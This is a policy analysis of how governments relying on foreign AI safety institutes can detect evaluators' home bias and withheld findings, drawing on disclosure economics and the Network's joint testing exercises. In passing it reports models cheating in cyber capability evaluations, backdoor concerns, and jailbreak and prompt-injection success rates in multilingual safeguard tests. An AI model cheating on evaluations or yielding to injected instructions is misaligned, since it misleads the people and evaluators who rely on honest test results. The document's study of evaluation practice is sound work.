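# Reducing national bias when states rely on foreign AI evaluations

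## Why states that rely on foreign AI evaluators look for safeguards

A government AI evaluation is a set of tests that a state body runs on an AI model to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Most tests concern danger. Testers may give the model a simulated computer network to break into, question it on chemistry or biology that would help someone build a weapon, or try to persuade it to answer requests it normally refuses. The results go to ministries and security agencies, often to the company that made the model, and sometimes to the public.

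An evaluator is any body that tests AI models. The evaluators that matter most to governments are the national AI safety institutes. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described all three as technical government offices that centre on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. By the autumn of 2024, Araujo, Fort and Guest counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute or something close to one.

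Both original institutes have since changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) later that year, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency to which the centre belongs, uses the new name on the centre's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as does UK AISI in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post of 12 October. The background is an executive order of 29 September 2026 which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". US CAISI is still the more familiar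 name, and the "US" distinguishes it from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has the same initials.

Few countries could copy these offices quickly. Araujo and colleagues put British funding at £100 million up to 2030 and Canada's at C$50 million. UK AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, and it spent two years building the software that runs its tests. In June 2026 it released parts of that software with a manual so that other organisations could build "their own AISI", which removes some of the engineering work. Computing power is harder to give away. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can often do more when it runs for longer, so a test that uses little computing power can miss what a model is capable of. In July 2026 France's institute published advice on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. Most countries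 that will face these shortages are poorer than France.

States rely on foreign evaluators partly because they have no leading AI developer within their borders. Many could afford a budget like that of US CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Garance Burke of the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, noted that institutes in the same jurisdiction as leading developers get information more directly. The most valuable kind is pre-deployment access, which means access to a model before its public release, because a warning then arrives while there is still time to prepare. Even Britain has no guarantee of this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed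 out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. They also noted that the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from it, and that access returned after 17 days.

Governments without such an institute still have to make decisions about AI. A health ministry may want to know whether a model is safe to use in hospitals, and a central bank may want to know whether a new release makes its systems easier to attack. In the US, NIST has announced an agreement under which US CAISI supports evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. A country with no comparable office reads what another country's office has published, or asks an ally. A government that bases decisions on AI tests run by another country's institute is a relying state, and the state that institute belongs to is the home state. States rely on foreign institutes to different degrees.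 Australia, for example, has its own institute but still signed an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026 on best practice and the sharing of research findings.

### Home bias, strategic withholding and honest error

Home bias is a systematic tilt in an evaluator's choices or results in favour of its own state's models or interests. Strategic withholding is keeping back findings, or access to a model, because the home state would lose an advantage by sharing them. Home bias gives the relying state information that is wrong in a consistent direction, while withholding leaves it with outdated information or none, possibly without its knowledge. An institute can do either without the other. It may test scrupulously but share nothing abroad, or publish all its findings after biasing them.

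Evaluators can favour domestic developers without intending to. Staff who have worked with the same domestic developers for years know how to get the best performance from those developers' models, and may be less skilled with a foreign model they have just started using. This helps domestic developers in product comparisons, where a high score makes a model look better. It hurts them in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score makes a model look more dangerous, so an institute that wanted to protect a national champion would have reason to test its models less thoroughly.

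Honest errors, such as a broken tool, a bug in a scoring script or too few trials, should affect home and foreign models alike. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who missed this could misjudge a model from any country. More trials and a second team will usually reduce these errors, but they will not remove a bias that the second team shares. A single odd result could come from honest error or home bias, so a relying state has grounds to suspect home bias only when a run of results leans the same way.

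Silence is harder to interpret because evaluators have legitimate reasons to withhold information. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported in February that the British institute would not disclose detailed results and methods because of the risk of manipulation. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model for them. Canada's institute argued in 2026 for maximum transparency but allowed "selective disclosure", which would withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons or techniques for breaking a model's safeguards.

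Thurnherr's paper gives both such motives and national ones for withholding information. It sorts the British and American institutes' knowledge by how risky it is to share with other countries' institutes. Thurnherr considers standards, definitions of incidents and testing software safe to share by default. Detailed methods and the results of tests on released models need case-by-case judgement. Pre-release test results and pre-release access to models should be withheld for now, except perhaps from particular trusted allies. Thurnherr's reasons are that companies may stop cooperating if their secrets are shared, that leaks could help criminals, and that geopolitical competitors could use the information to erode the technological lead of the UK or the US. Only the last reason is strategic in the sense defined above; the others would apply even to an evaluator with no country. Thurnherr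 wrote as an academic at King's College London, so the paper is much stronger evidence that the reasoning is respectable than that either institute follows it. A relying state that asks for pre-release results and gets none cannot tell which of these reasons applied.

### Where bias can enter

Testing an AI system involves many choices, and for most of them a competent tester could defend more than one option, which leaves room for national bias.

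An institute whose tests are all fair can still mislead the states that rely on it by leaving some tests out. Its first choice is which models to test. In October 2024, UK AISI said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available, a rule that is neutral between countries on its face. US CAISI's official list of tasks covers the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems, but it mentions backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) only in connection with adversaries' systems. A relying state that buys from American and Chinese companies would presumably want somebody to check both for backdoors.

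The choice of benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, also partly decides the outcome. A test of programming skill and a test of refusing harmful requests can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The language of testing matters too. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post, institutes from ten jurisdictions agreed that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. An institute that tests only in English can tell a government little about how a model behaves in Swahili or Korean, and its scores may favour developers who focus on English.

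Elicitation means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. Testers rewrite instructions, supply tools, allow more attempts and raise the computing budget. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on computing changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. If an institute spends a month tuning its set-up for a domestic model and a day on a foreign one, every number in its report can be accurate, but the gap between the two models may still be largely due to the difference in effort. Readers will probably find this harder to spot than an odd choice of benchmark, unless the institute reports how much effort each model received.

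After an institute has scored a model, it still has to decide how to frame the results. UK AISI reported in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. One institute could emphasize the remaining lag in its headline, and another could emphasize how quickly open-weight models are catching up. Both headlines would be true, but a minister who read only one might choose the wrong policy.

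Finally, an institute can produce a biased record from unbiased tests if it publishes unflattering results on foreign models but withholds those on domestic ones. Such selection can reflect both home bias and strategic withholding. The American case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why results go unpublished. Burke reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why US CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still issues general guidance, including a draft open for comment until February 2027. It has also lost staff and has no permanent director, so a staff shortage could partly explain why the reports stopped.

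### The Network

Most of the leading institutes meet in one forum. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, as ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) records. It has ten members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, the only African member. China, home of the main rivals to the American developers, is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), attributed the change to long-term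 priorities and the pace of AI development.

The Network cannot compel a company to give access to a model or a member to disclose a finding. At the founding meeting, members committed to sharing research and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate" (quoted in Thurnherr), and each member decides for itself what is appropriate. The EU's AI Office regulates companies, but under EU law and for the EU market. The Network mainly produces joint tests and guidance. Its first best-practice document, announced in July in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), advises outside evaluators on setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and eliciting capabilities.

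NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), released on 13 February to announce the Network's consensus, also states that US CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions go on. It adds that the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

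The ordinary reading is that any national delegation does this. The same sentence goes on to support "gold-standard measurement science". The wording also echoes the US center's standing mandate from its 2025 renaming, to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", which ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduced. That mandate concerns foreign rules and doesn't directly affect test scores. The US is also not alone in serving its own side first. UK AISI says it focuses on the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners, and engages with the Network "broadly".

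The suspicious reading starts from the fact that the same office tests AI models and promotes American interests. Its mandate includes working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, and it is the industry's main point of contact in the US government. An office with those duties has a motive to favour testing rules that suit American models. Events since February have strengthened the suspicion. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House. Burke found critics who feared that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry, and others who thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The evaluator therefore has a declared interest in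 the outcome. None of this is evidence that its results are biased, but a state relying on them has to ask how far that interest affects the tests.

### Four hedges

A hedge limits the harm to a state that relies on foreign evaluators if one of them is biased or silent. Governments that cannot do the testing themselves can use four hedges.

A relying state can avoid depending on a single source by reading several institutes' results on a model, say British, Japanese and American, before it acts. Evaluators from different states have different interests, so one may publish what another withholds, and a disagreement between them at least alerts the reader. Thurnherr gives a related reason for some duplication of work, arguing that several institutes should scrutinise certain results and methods because too much sharing could leave them all with the same approach and the same mistakes.

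Separate reports are hard to compare when each institute has picked its own tasks, prompts and budgets. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes plan a test together and run or score it in parts, so no single institute makes all the choices that could introduce bias. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes the British-American agreement of 2024, in which the two institutes said they intended to run at least one such exercise on a publicly accessible model. By the end of that year they had also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The Network had findings from a first multilateral exercise ready for its launch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET*.

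Secondment, the placing of one body's employee in another for a fixed time, is meant to show the relying state what the final report leaves out. Outsiders rarely see the discarded runs, the arguments over the wording of a headline, or which models went untested. An engineer from the relying state who works with the foreign team might see some of this, and would also bring skills home. The British-American agreement included a plan to explore personnel exchanges, but both of those institutes had expertise to trade. A state with no institute would have less to offer in return for a placement.

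Outsiders can't check a score published on its own, so a relying state can also demand that the evaluator publish the tasks, prompts, tools, computing budgets, number of attempts and scoring rules behind each score. In February 2026, the Network's members endorsed the principle that evaluators should report their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results, and should describe the elicitation behind each test. They left open what an evaluator should withhold when a full description would also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

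## What theory says about relying on several interested evaluators

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether parties with different interests will expose what any one of them would hide, mostly with salesmen, lobbyists and expert witnesses in mind. In their models, one or more informed parties, called senders, report to a less informed decision maker. Here the evaluators are the senders and the state relying on them is the decision maker. Economists didn't build these models for AI testing, so each result applies only as far as its assumptions hold for AI institutes.

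### Reading silence as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who decides how much of it to buy. The salesman can withhold data but can't misreport them, because the buyer can check claims or the law forbids false ones. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy and the buyer weighs every report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, including the unfavorable data. Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

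For example, suppose an institute has rated the danger of a domestic model from 1 to 10, with every rating equally likely, and its government wants the model to look safe. If a relying state took silence to mean an average rating of 5.5, the institute would publish any rating of 5 or lower. Silence would then mean a rating between 6 and 10, or 8 on average, so an institute with a 6 or a 7 would publish too. The remaining ratings average 9, so an institute with an 8 would also publish, and then one with a 9 would do the same to avoid being taken for a 10. Only an institute with a 10 would stay silent, so the relying state could infer that rating from the silence.

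For this to work, the relying state has to know which way the home state wants to push it. That is usually easy to guess with a domestic model, but with a rival country's model, a missing report may mean that the model did well. The relying state must also be willing to act on its suspicion, but a health ministry that treated every missing report as the worst possible result would approve almost nothing.

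The relying state must know that the finding exists, and this is the condition that fails most clearly. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof assumes an extreme version of this condition, in which the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders often can't tell whether an institute has tested a particular model. An institute may also have nothing to report because it is short of staff, as US CAISI may have been in 2026, or because it has no access to the model.

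Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the firm's future earnings. Later work generalised the point, which Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017) summarise in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*: if there is some chance that an expert has no information, an expert with unwelcome information can pass as uninformed.

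A simple case shows how much the institute can hide. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and let q be the probability that the institute has tested it. The institute publishes findings below some threshold t and hides those above it. In equilibrium, t equals the danger that the relying state infers from silence, which gives t = 100 × (1 − √(1 − q))/q. If the relying state thinks it 50% likely that the test took place, the institute can hide every finding above 59. At 90%, it can hide those above 76. At 99%, it can still hide those above 91, so even slight doubt about whether a test took place lets the institute hide roughly the most dangerous tenth of possible findings.

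Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports the same reasoning. In its model, investors may learn whether a firm has received information, and the more likely they are to learn this, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosure. This implies that a dated public list of the models an institute has tested, even without results, would put pressure on the institute to publish its results, while revealing nothing about dangerous methods.

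Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb. The buyer isn't fooled on average, because he assumes that the unreported items are no better than the worst reported one, but he never learns what they were. A ministry with two people reading a ten-page summary of several hundred test runs is in much the same position.

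### Adding evaluators with other interests

If suspicion alone isn't enough, a relying state can look for somebody with a reason to speak. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) credit Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 analysis of competing informants with finding conditions under which every equilibrium reveals everything. In a later version of the paper, they give the central condition, which is that whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known.

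This condition requires an evaluator that has both the finding and a motive to publish it, and AI institutes meet it unevenly. Washington has an obvious motive to publicise a flaw in a Chinese model, but fewer evaluators would publicise one in an American model. The Network's other nine members are all on cooperative terms with the US, and UK AISI depends on American developers for access before release. China's government would have the clearest motive, but an American company would be very unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator an unreleased model.

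Gentzkow and Kamenica let senders choose what tests to run as well as what to report. Their argument relies on the fact that each sender can add to the information the others provide but can't remove any of it. A set of reports is therefore unstable if any sender would prefer the decision maker to know more. Gentzkow and Kamenica compared competing senders with colluding ones, more senders with fewer, and opposed interests with aligned ones. More competition never made the set of possible outcomes less informative as a whole, but some outcomes can't be ranked against each other, and the decision maker can then end up worse off.

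With two or more senders, full revelation is always one possible equilibrium, even if every sender would rather reveal nothing, because no sender alone can hide what another has revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this prediction "seemingly unappealing" and see a case for focusing on the least informative equilibrium instead. Institutes that all prefer silence will probably end up in that equilibrium.

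The theorem also depends on assumptions that don't hold in AI testing. It assumes that tests cost nothing and that any sender can run any test, but institutes' budgets differ widely, and a developer may give one institute access to a model months before another gets it. It assumes that senders start with no private information, but institutes talk to developers regularly. It assumes that the decision maker can process every report without effort, which a government with no testers can't do. Gentzkow and Kamenica also cite work by Li and Norman showing that when senders report in sequence, as institutes usually do, an extra sender can reduce the information revealed.

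Even when the tests are already done, evaluators may face costs for disclosing or concealing the results. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, found that the effect of adding senders depends on which of the two is costly. If disclosure is costly, each sender discloses less when there are others, and the decision maker can be worse off with more senders, even when their interests conflict. If concealment is costly, extra senders encourage disclosure. An institute that publishes an unwelcome result risks its relations with the company that supplied the model, so at present the costs fall largely on disclosure. A legal duty to report, or a foreign colleague who saw the test, would make concealment costly and each additional institute more useful.

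In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (2017), the same three economists show that experts gather less information when they expect others to gather it, and that a decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others lean the opposite way. An institute with a tight budget might reasonably skip a model that it expects UK AISI to test. If several institutes do this, a state that thinks it is relying on ten evaluators may be relying on the work of one or two.

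A relying state can sometimes do better by pairing governments with similar interests, although the usual advice is to pair opponents. Bhattacharya and colleagues showed this in a model where each of two experts is informed with some probability, and an informed expert can either report the truth or plead ignorance. When the experts have opposed interests, only one of them is willing to report any given finding, so if each is informed half the time, every finding comes out half the time. Like-minded experts are both willing to report the findings that suit them, which come out 75% of the time if the experts learn things independently, but neither ever reports the rest. When both plead ignorance, the decision maker can still infer that they may be withholding a finding, because two experts are less likely to both be ignorant than one is alone.

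They found that opposed experts are better only when the experts are likely enough to be informed or uninformed together. Below that threshold, like-minded experts do better, and under common assumptions they always do better when the experts' information is independent. The correlation among AI institutes is probably high enough to favour opposed ones, because a developer that withholds a model leaves several institutes uninformed at once, and one that releases the model's weights lets all of them test it. However, nobody has measured this correlation, and two rival institutes that both lack access can tell a relying state nothing.

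### Reports that nobody can check

The models above assume that evaluators never make false reports. That assumption fits a published test that another laboratory can rerun, but a confidential briefing or a bare score is closer to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't verify. Verification matters even when an institute reports its score accurately, because the test behind the score may have been half-hearted.

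In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. A single expert withholds a good deal of information, and adding a second never produces full revelation. Consulting the second expert helps when the two lean in opposite directions, but never when they lean the same way. By this result, a second institute whose government also wants American models to look safe would do nothing to reduce home bias. It might still catch a broken test script, since real testers make honest mistakes and the experts in this model do not.

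Battaglini (2002) reached a more hopeful result in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. When a question has more than one dimension, two experts can reveal everything they know, however large their conflict of interest with the decision maker. Battaglini's 1999 working version opens with the American debate over the Clean Air Act in 1977, in which environmentalists supplied the evidence on health and the car industry's side supplied the evidence on jobs. The decision maker can rely on each expert for the part of the question where that expert has no reason to mislead, then combine the answers. With two dimensions and simple preferences, this requires that the outcomes most wanted by the two experts and the decision maker do not all lie on one line. The equilibrium still holds if there is a small chance that an expert misperceives the truth, unlike full revelation in one dimension.

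Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea in the laboratory using a two-part question with two possible answers to each part. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one. How much they learned depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched theirs on a particular part.

A relying state could use institutes in this way, discounting an American ranking of American models against Chinese ones but accepting American measurements of how much a larger computing budget improves a model's hacking. But Battaglini assumes that the decision maker knows exactly what each expert wants. Although governments publish their commercial aims, they seldom disclose what their intelligence agencies would like to keep secret.

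Battaggion and Karakoç (2022) studied experts whose biases are uncertain and found that two experts with correlated information can sometimes be more useful than two with independent information, because high correlation may discourage a strongly biased expert from misreporting. Institutes that run the same tasks on the same model are in a similar position, since each can expect the other's results to contradict any it made up.

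### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose that n evaluators score the same model out of 100. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation, or typical size, of s, and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, of the sum of the errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

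s²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

With s = 10, the typical error of the mean is:

| Number of evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, three evaluators are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure to 1.7. The correlations in the table are illustrative, but they show that a relying state gains more from a few institutes that work differently than from many that work alike.

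Home bias is simpler, because the bias in the mean score is the average of the institutes' biases. If one of three institutes scores a model's danger 15 points too low and the other two are unbiased, the mean is 5 points too low. If one of the others is a rival that scores it 15 points too high, the two errors cancel out. If all three score it 15 points too low, the mean is also 15 points too low, and adding more institutes with the same bias doesn't change that.

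Agreement between evaluators can mislead readers. Two evaluators with unrelated errors will typically differ by about 14 points, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 will differ by about 9. The correlated pair looks more reliable, although its average is less accurate. A shared bias produces no disagreement, so comparing how institutes treat home and foreign models can reveal only a bias that differs between institutes.

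### The arithmetic of disclosure

Adding more institutes affects withholding differently, because disclosure by one institute can be enough. Suppose three institutes have the same alarming finding and each discloses it with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. The probability that all three stay silent is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the relying state hears of the finding 87.5% of the time.

Now suppose that one government can silence all three institutes and does so with a probability of 0.4. The relying state can learn of the finding only in the other 60% of cases, and in those it does so 87.5% of the time, so its overall chance of learning is 52.5%. Adding institutes raises this chance towards 60% but never above it. Bhattacharya and colleagues use the same structure for two experts who test the same data. If the data are useless, neither expert learns anything, however well they test.

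Adding one evaluator outside that government's reach raises the chance of disclosure more than adding any number inside it. If the outside evaluator also has the finding and there is a 50% chance that it discloses it, adding it to the original three raises the chance of disclosure from 52.5% to 76%. Even with only two institutes, one inside the government's reach and one outside, the chance is 65%.

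The same figures show how much silence should reassure a relying state. Suppose the state initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that all three institutes would know if it were. If nobody can silence the institutes jointly, silence from all three lowers that chance to 3%. If one government can, it falls only to about 11%, the same as after silence from a single independent institute. These calculations assume that each institute's willingness to speak stays the same as others join, but work by Kartik and colleagues suggests that it may fall.

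### What makes institutes err and fall silent together

Shared software is one source of correlated error. A fault in Inspect, UK AISI's testing platform, or in a scoring script that institutes share alongside it, affects every institute that uses the faulty software. For example, a script that fails to detect a certain kind of cheating by a model in London will also miss it in Seoul.

Shared benchmarks spread errors in a similar way. If a developer has trained a model on a widely used set of tasks, the model will score too high at every institute that runs them. If the tasks are all in English, every institute will miss the same failures in other languages. Shared guidance on elicitation can also lead institutes to stop at the same point, so that they all underestimate a model that could do more with another method.

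Governments and companies mainly cause evaluators to withhold findings. Allies share intelligence under agreements that limit what each may publish, and they may share an interest in protecting the same companies. The leading closed models also come from a few firms, so one firm can leave several institutes with nothing to report if it refuses them access, either by its own choice or because a government asks it to, as the White House did in September 2026. Anyone can download open-weight models, so an institute with enough computing power can test them after release without permission. This gives a relying state better protection against withheld findings on open-weight models than on closed ones.

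Thurnherr called the danger of too much sharing a research "monoculture". The paper's framework for deciding what to share accounts for leaks and company secrets, but Thurnherr left monoculture to future research. Thurnherr also noted that a strategy may be harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several others, which would make a shared mistake last longer as well as spread further.

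Sharing tools can still be worthwhile, because a good common tool makes each institute more accurate. Suppose three institutes use their own tools, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The average of their results is then off by about 6.8. If a shared tool raises the correlation to 0.6, the average is just as accurate once each institute's own error falls to 8, and more accurate below that. Such an improvement seems quite likely for a new institute with little experience. This calculation covers only random error. A shared tool does not reduce bias in which models the institutes choose to evaluate or how much effort they spend on them, and it may make that bias look like a common standard.

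### Mean, median or most alarming report

A relying state with several reports must combine them into one judgement. It can take the mean, the median (the middle score), or the most alarming report. The table compares these rules for three institutes and a model whose true danger score is 50.

| What goes wrong | Mean | Median | Most alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute scores 30 too low | 40 | 50 | 50 |
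| Two institutes score 30 too low | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All three score 30 too low | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One institute scores 30 too high | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Unrelated random errors of typical size 10 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 58.5 on average |

Averaging the institutes' reports lets every biased institute shift the result a little. Taking the median of three reports limits the influence of one biased institute, but two that share a bias can determine the result, so this method suits a panel of two close allies and one outsider poorly. Adopting the most alarming report protects against institutes that play down danger, as long as one is honest. However, it also lets any institute that exaggerates determine the result, and an institute has a reason to exaggerate if its government would like to see a competitor's model banned.

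The main drawback of following the most alarming report is false alarms. If each institute independently raises a false alarm for about 5% of safe models, at least one of three will do so for 14% of safe models, and at least one of ten for 40%. A relying state that acts only when at least two of three institutes raise an alarm, which is equivalent to taking the median of their yes-or-no warnings, would face a false alarm for less than 1% of safe models. Shared tools weaken that protection because they make institutes raise the same false alarms.

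When institutes may withhold findings, a state that waits for two reports is more likely to miss a danger than one that acts on a single report. In the example above, where each of three institutes discloses with a probability of 0.5, at least two disclose 50% of the time and at least one does 87.5% of the time. Adding the government that can silence all three lowers these figures to 30% and 52.5%. No rule for combining reports can recover one that is missing. If three institutes would have scored a model's danger at 30, 40 and 80, and the third withholds its score, the mean falls from 50 to 35, the median from 40 to 35, and the highest score from 80 to 40.

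A relying state can use different rules at different stages. Before a ministry buys a model, one alarming report is enough reason to ask the other institutes whether they tested it, and how. For a disruptive step such as withdrawing a model from hospitals, the median of their assessments is a safer guide if the institutes' governments have different interests. If the governments are close allies, two agreeing reports deserve less weight than two independent ones would, and a credible warning from outside the alliance deserves more.

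## What the joint testing exercises found

Most of the public evidence on how far institutes from different states disagree comes from three joint testing exercises that the Network's members ran between November 2024 and July 2025. They seem not to have run a fourth by December 2026, although South Korea and Singapore published a smaller exercise of their own in January 2026. The exercises show how much institutes can differ for reasons other than home bias, though they were not designed to measure that bias. A state looking for home bias would have to distinguish it from these other differences.

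### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They were studying testing methods, so they used public benchmarks, including two they thought had probably become too easy for the best models.

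On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three teams tested the model in nearly the same way. Each showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the American team measured accuracy of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together.

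The teams traced the gap to the token limit, which caps how much text the model may write while it reasons (a token is a word or part of one), and to parsing, the way a script picks the final answer out of that text. A model that can solve a question is still marked wrong if it reaches the limit before answering or if the script fails to recognise its answer. After the teams debugged their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

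GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if Singapore ran them all, about 80 answers changed from wrong to right. A government that saw only Singapore's original result would have believed the model got one problem in ten wrong, when the corrected figure was about one in 26. An institute working alone might never have looked for the fault, because 89.9% is a plausible score.

The teams' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, and this time there was no bug to fix. The American team reported an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives, of 82.7. The Singaporean team reported 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The teams had deliberately prompted the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The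 American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to this benchmark.

The American institute therefore put the most work into an American model and reported the best score for it, 9.4 points above the British institute's score. Home bias would produce the same pattern in a test where a high score flatters the developer. But a more thorough tester would get a higher score with any model, and the three institutes tested no model from another country for comparison. They varied the prompts deliberately and published the differences, so thoroughness is a much more likely explanation than bias. The result still shows that ordinary differences in elicitation moved a score by more than nine points.

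The teams found that a range of scores across prompting strategies described the model better than any single score. They also discussed registering their methods before a test begins and agreeing in advance how to report negative results. Both steps would make it harder for an institute to choose a flattering method after seeing the scores.

### Ten languages and two repeat runs

The American institute also ran a benchmark in fourteen languages during the pilot, with worked examples only in English. Network members concluded that native speakers could make such tests more balanced, and by February 2025 they had organised a larger exercise based on that idea. Singapore and Japan led the main part, which tested whether two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. The models were Mistral Large, from a French company, and Gemma 2, from Google (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual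 Joint Testing Exercise*).

The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to break its rules). The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, although some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third AI model judged each answer, and speakers of the language at the participating institutes also reviewed the answers. When the model and the human reviewers disagreed, the human verdict counted.

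On average across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The automated judge disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases, but on no more than 5% of cases in four of the ten languages. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

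Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones. Both kept Singapore's settings but ran the models on slightly different computing set-ups, so these runs were the closest the exercise came to independent replication. Vij and colleagues give no figure for how closely the results agreed with Singapore's. They report that several pre-test runs in English and Japanese were "sufficiently consistent", but give no figure for those either.

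The Japanese institute's published results allow a rough comparison with the joint findings. In its tests, prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to override the model's orders, succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. That implies the model behaved safely in about 36% of the Japanese cases, compared with around 50% for at least one model in the joint findings. However, Japan seems to have scored its own runs automatically, while human raters produced the joint figures, so the gap may have nothing to do with the computing set-up. Australia and Japan did the resource-intensive part of a replication, but a state relying on the evaluations still can't tell from the published results whether it succeeded.

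Raters from different countries also applied different standards. One prompt was written as if T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* were under copyright, but the Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In another case, the model gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, but only the French rater found the answer detailed enough to be dangerous. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth attributable to the raters.

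None of these disagreements favours a particular country's developers. But the exercise allowed for favouritism, because raters could see which model had written each answer. The Japanese institute reported this and recommended blind rating, and a published excerpt from the Kiswahili scoring sheet shows "Gemma" or "Mistral" beside each answer. France scored the French answers, so French raters judged a French company's model against an American one. They found both models acceptable more than 90% of the time on two of the three datasets, which shows no sign of favouritism. Outsiders can't check more closely, because Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which score.

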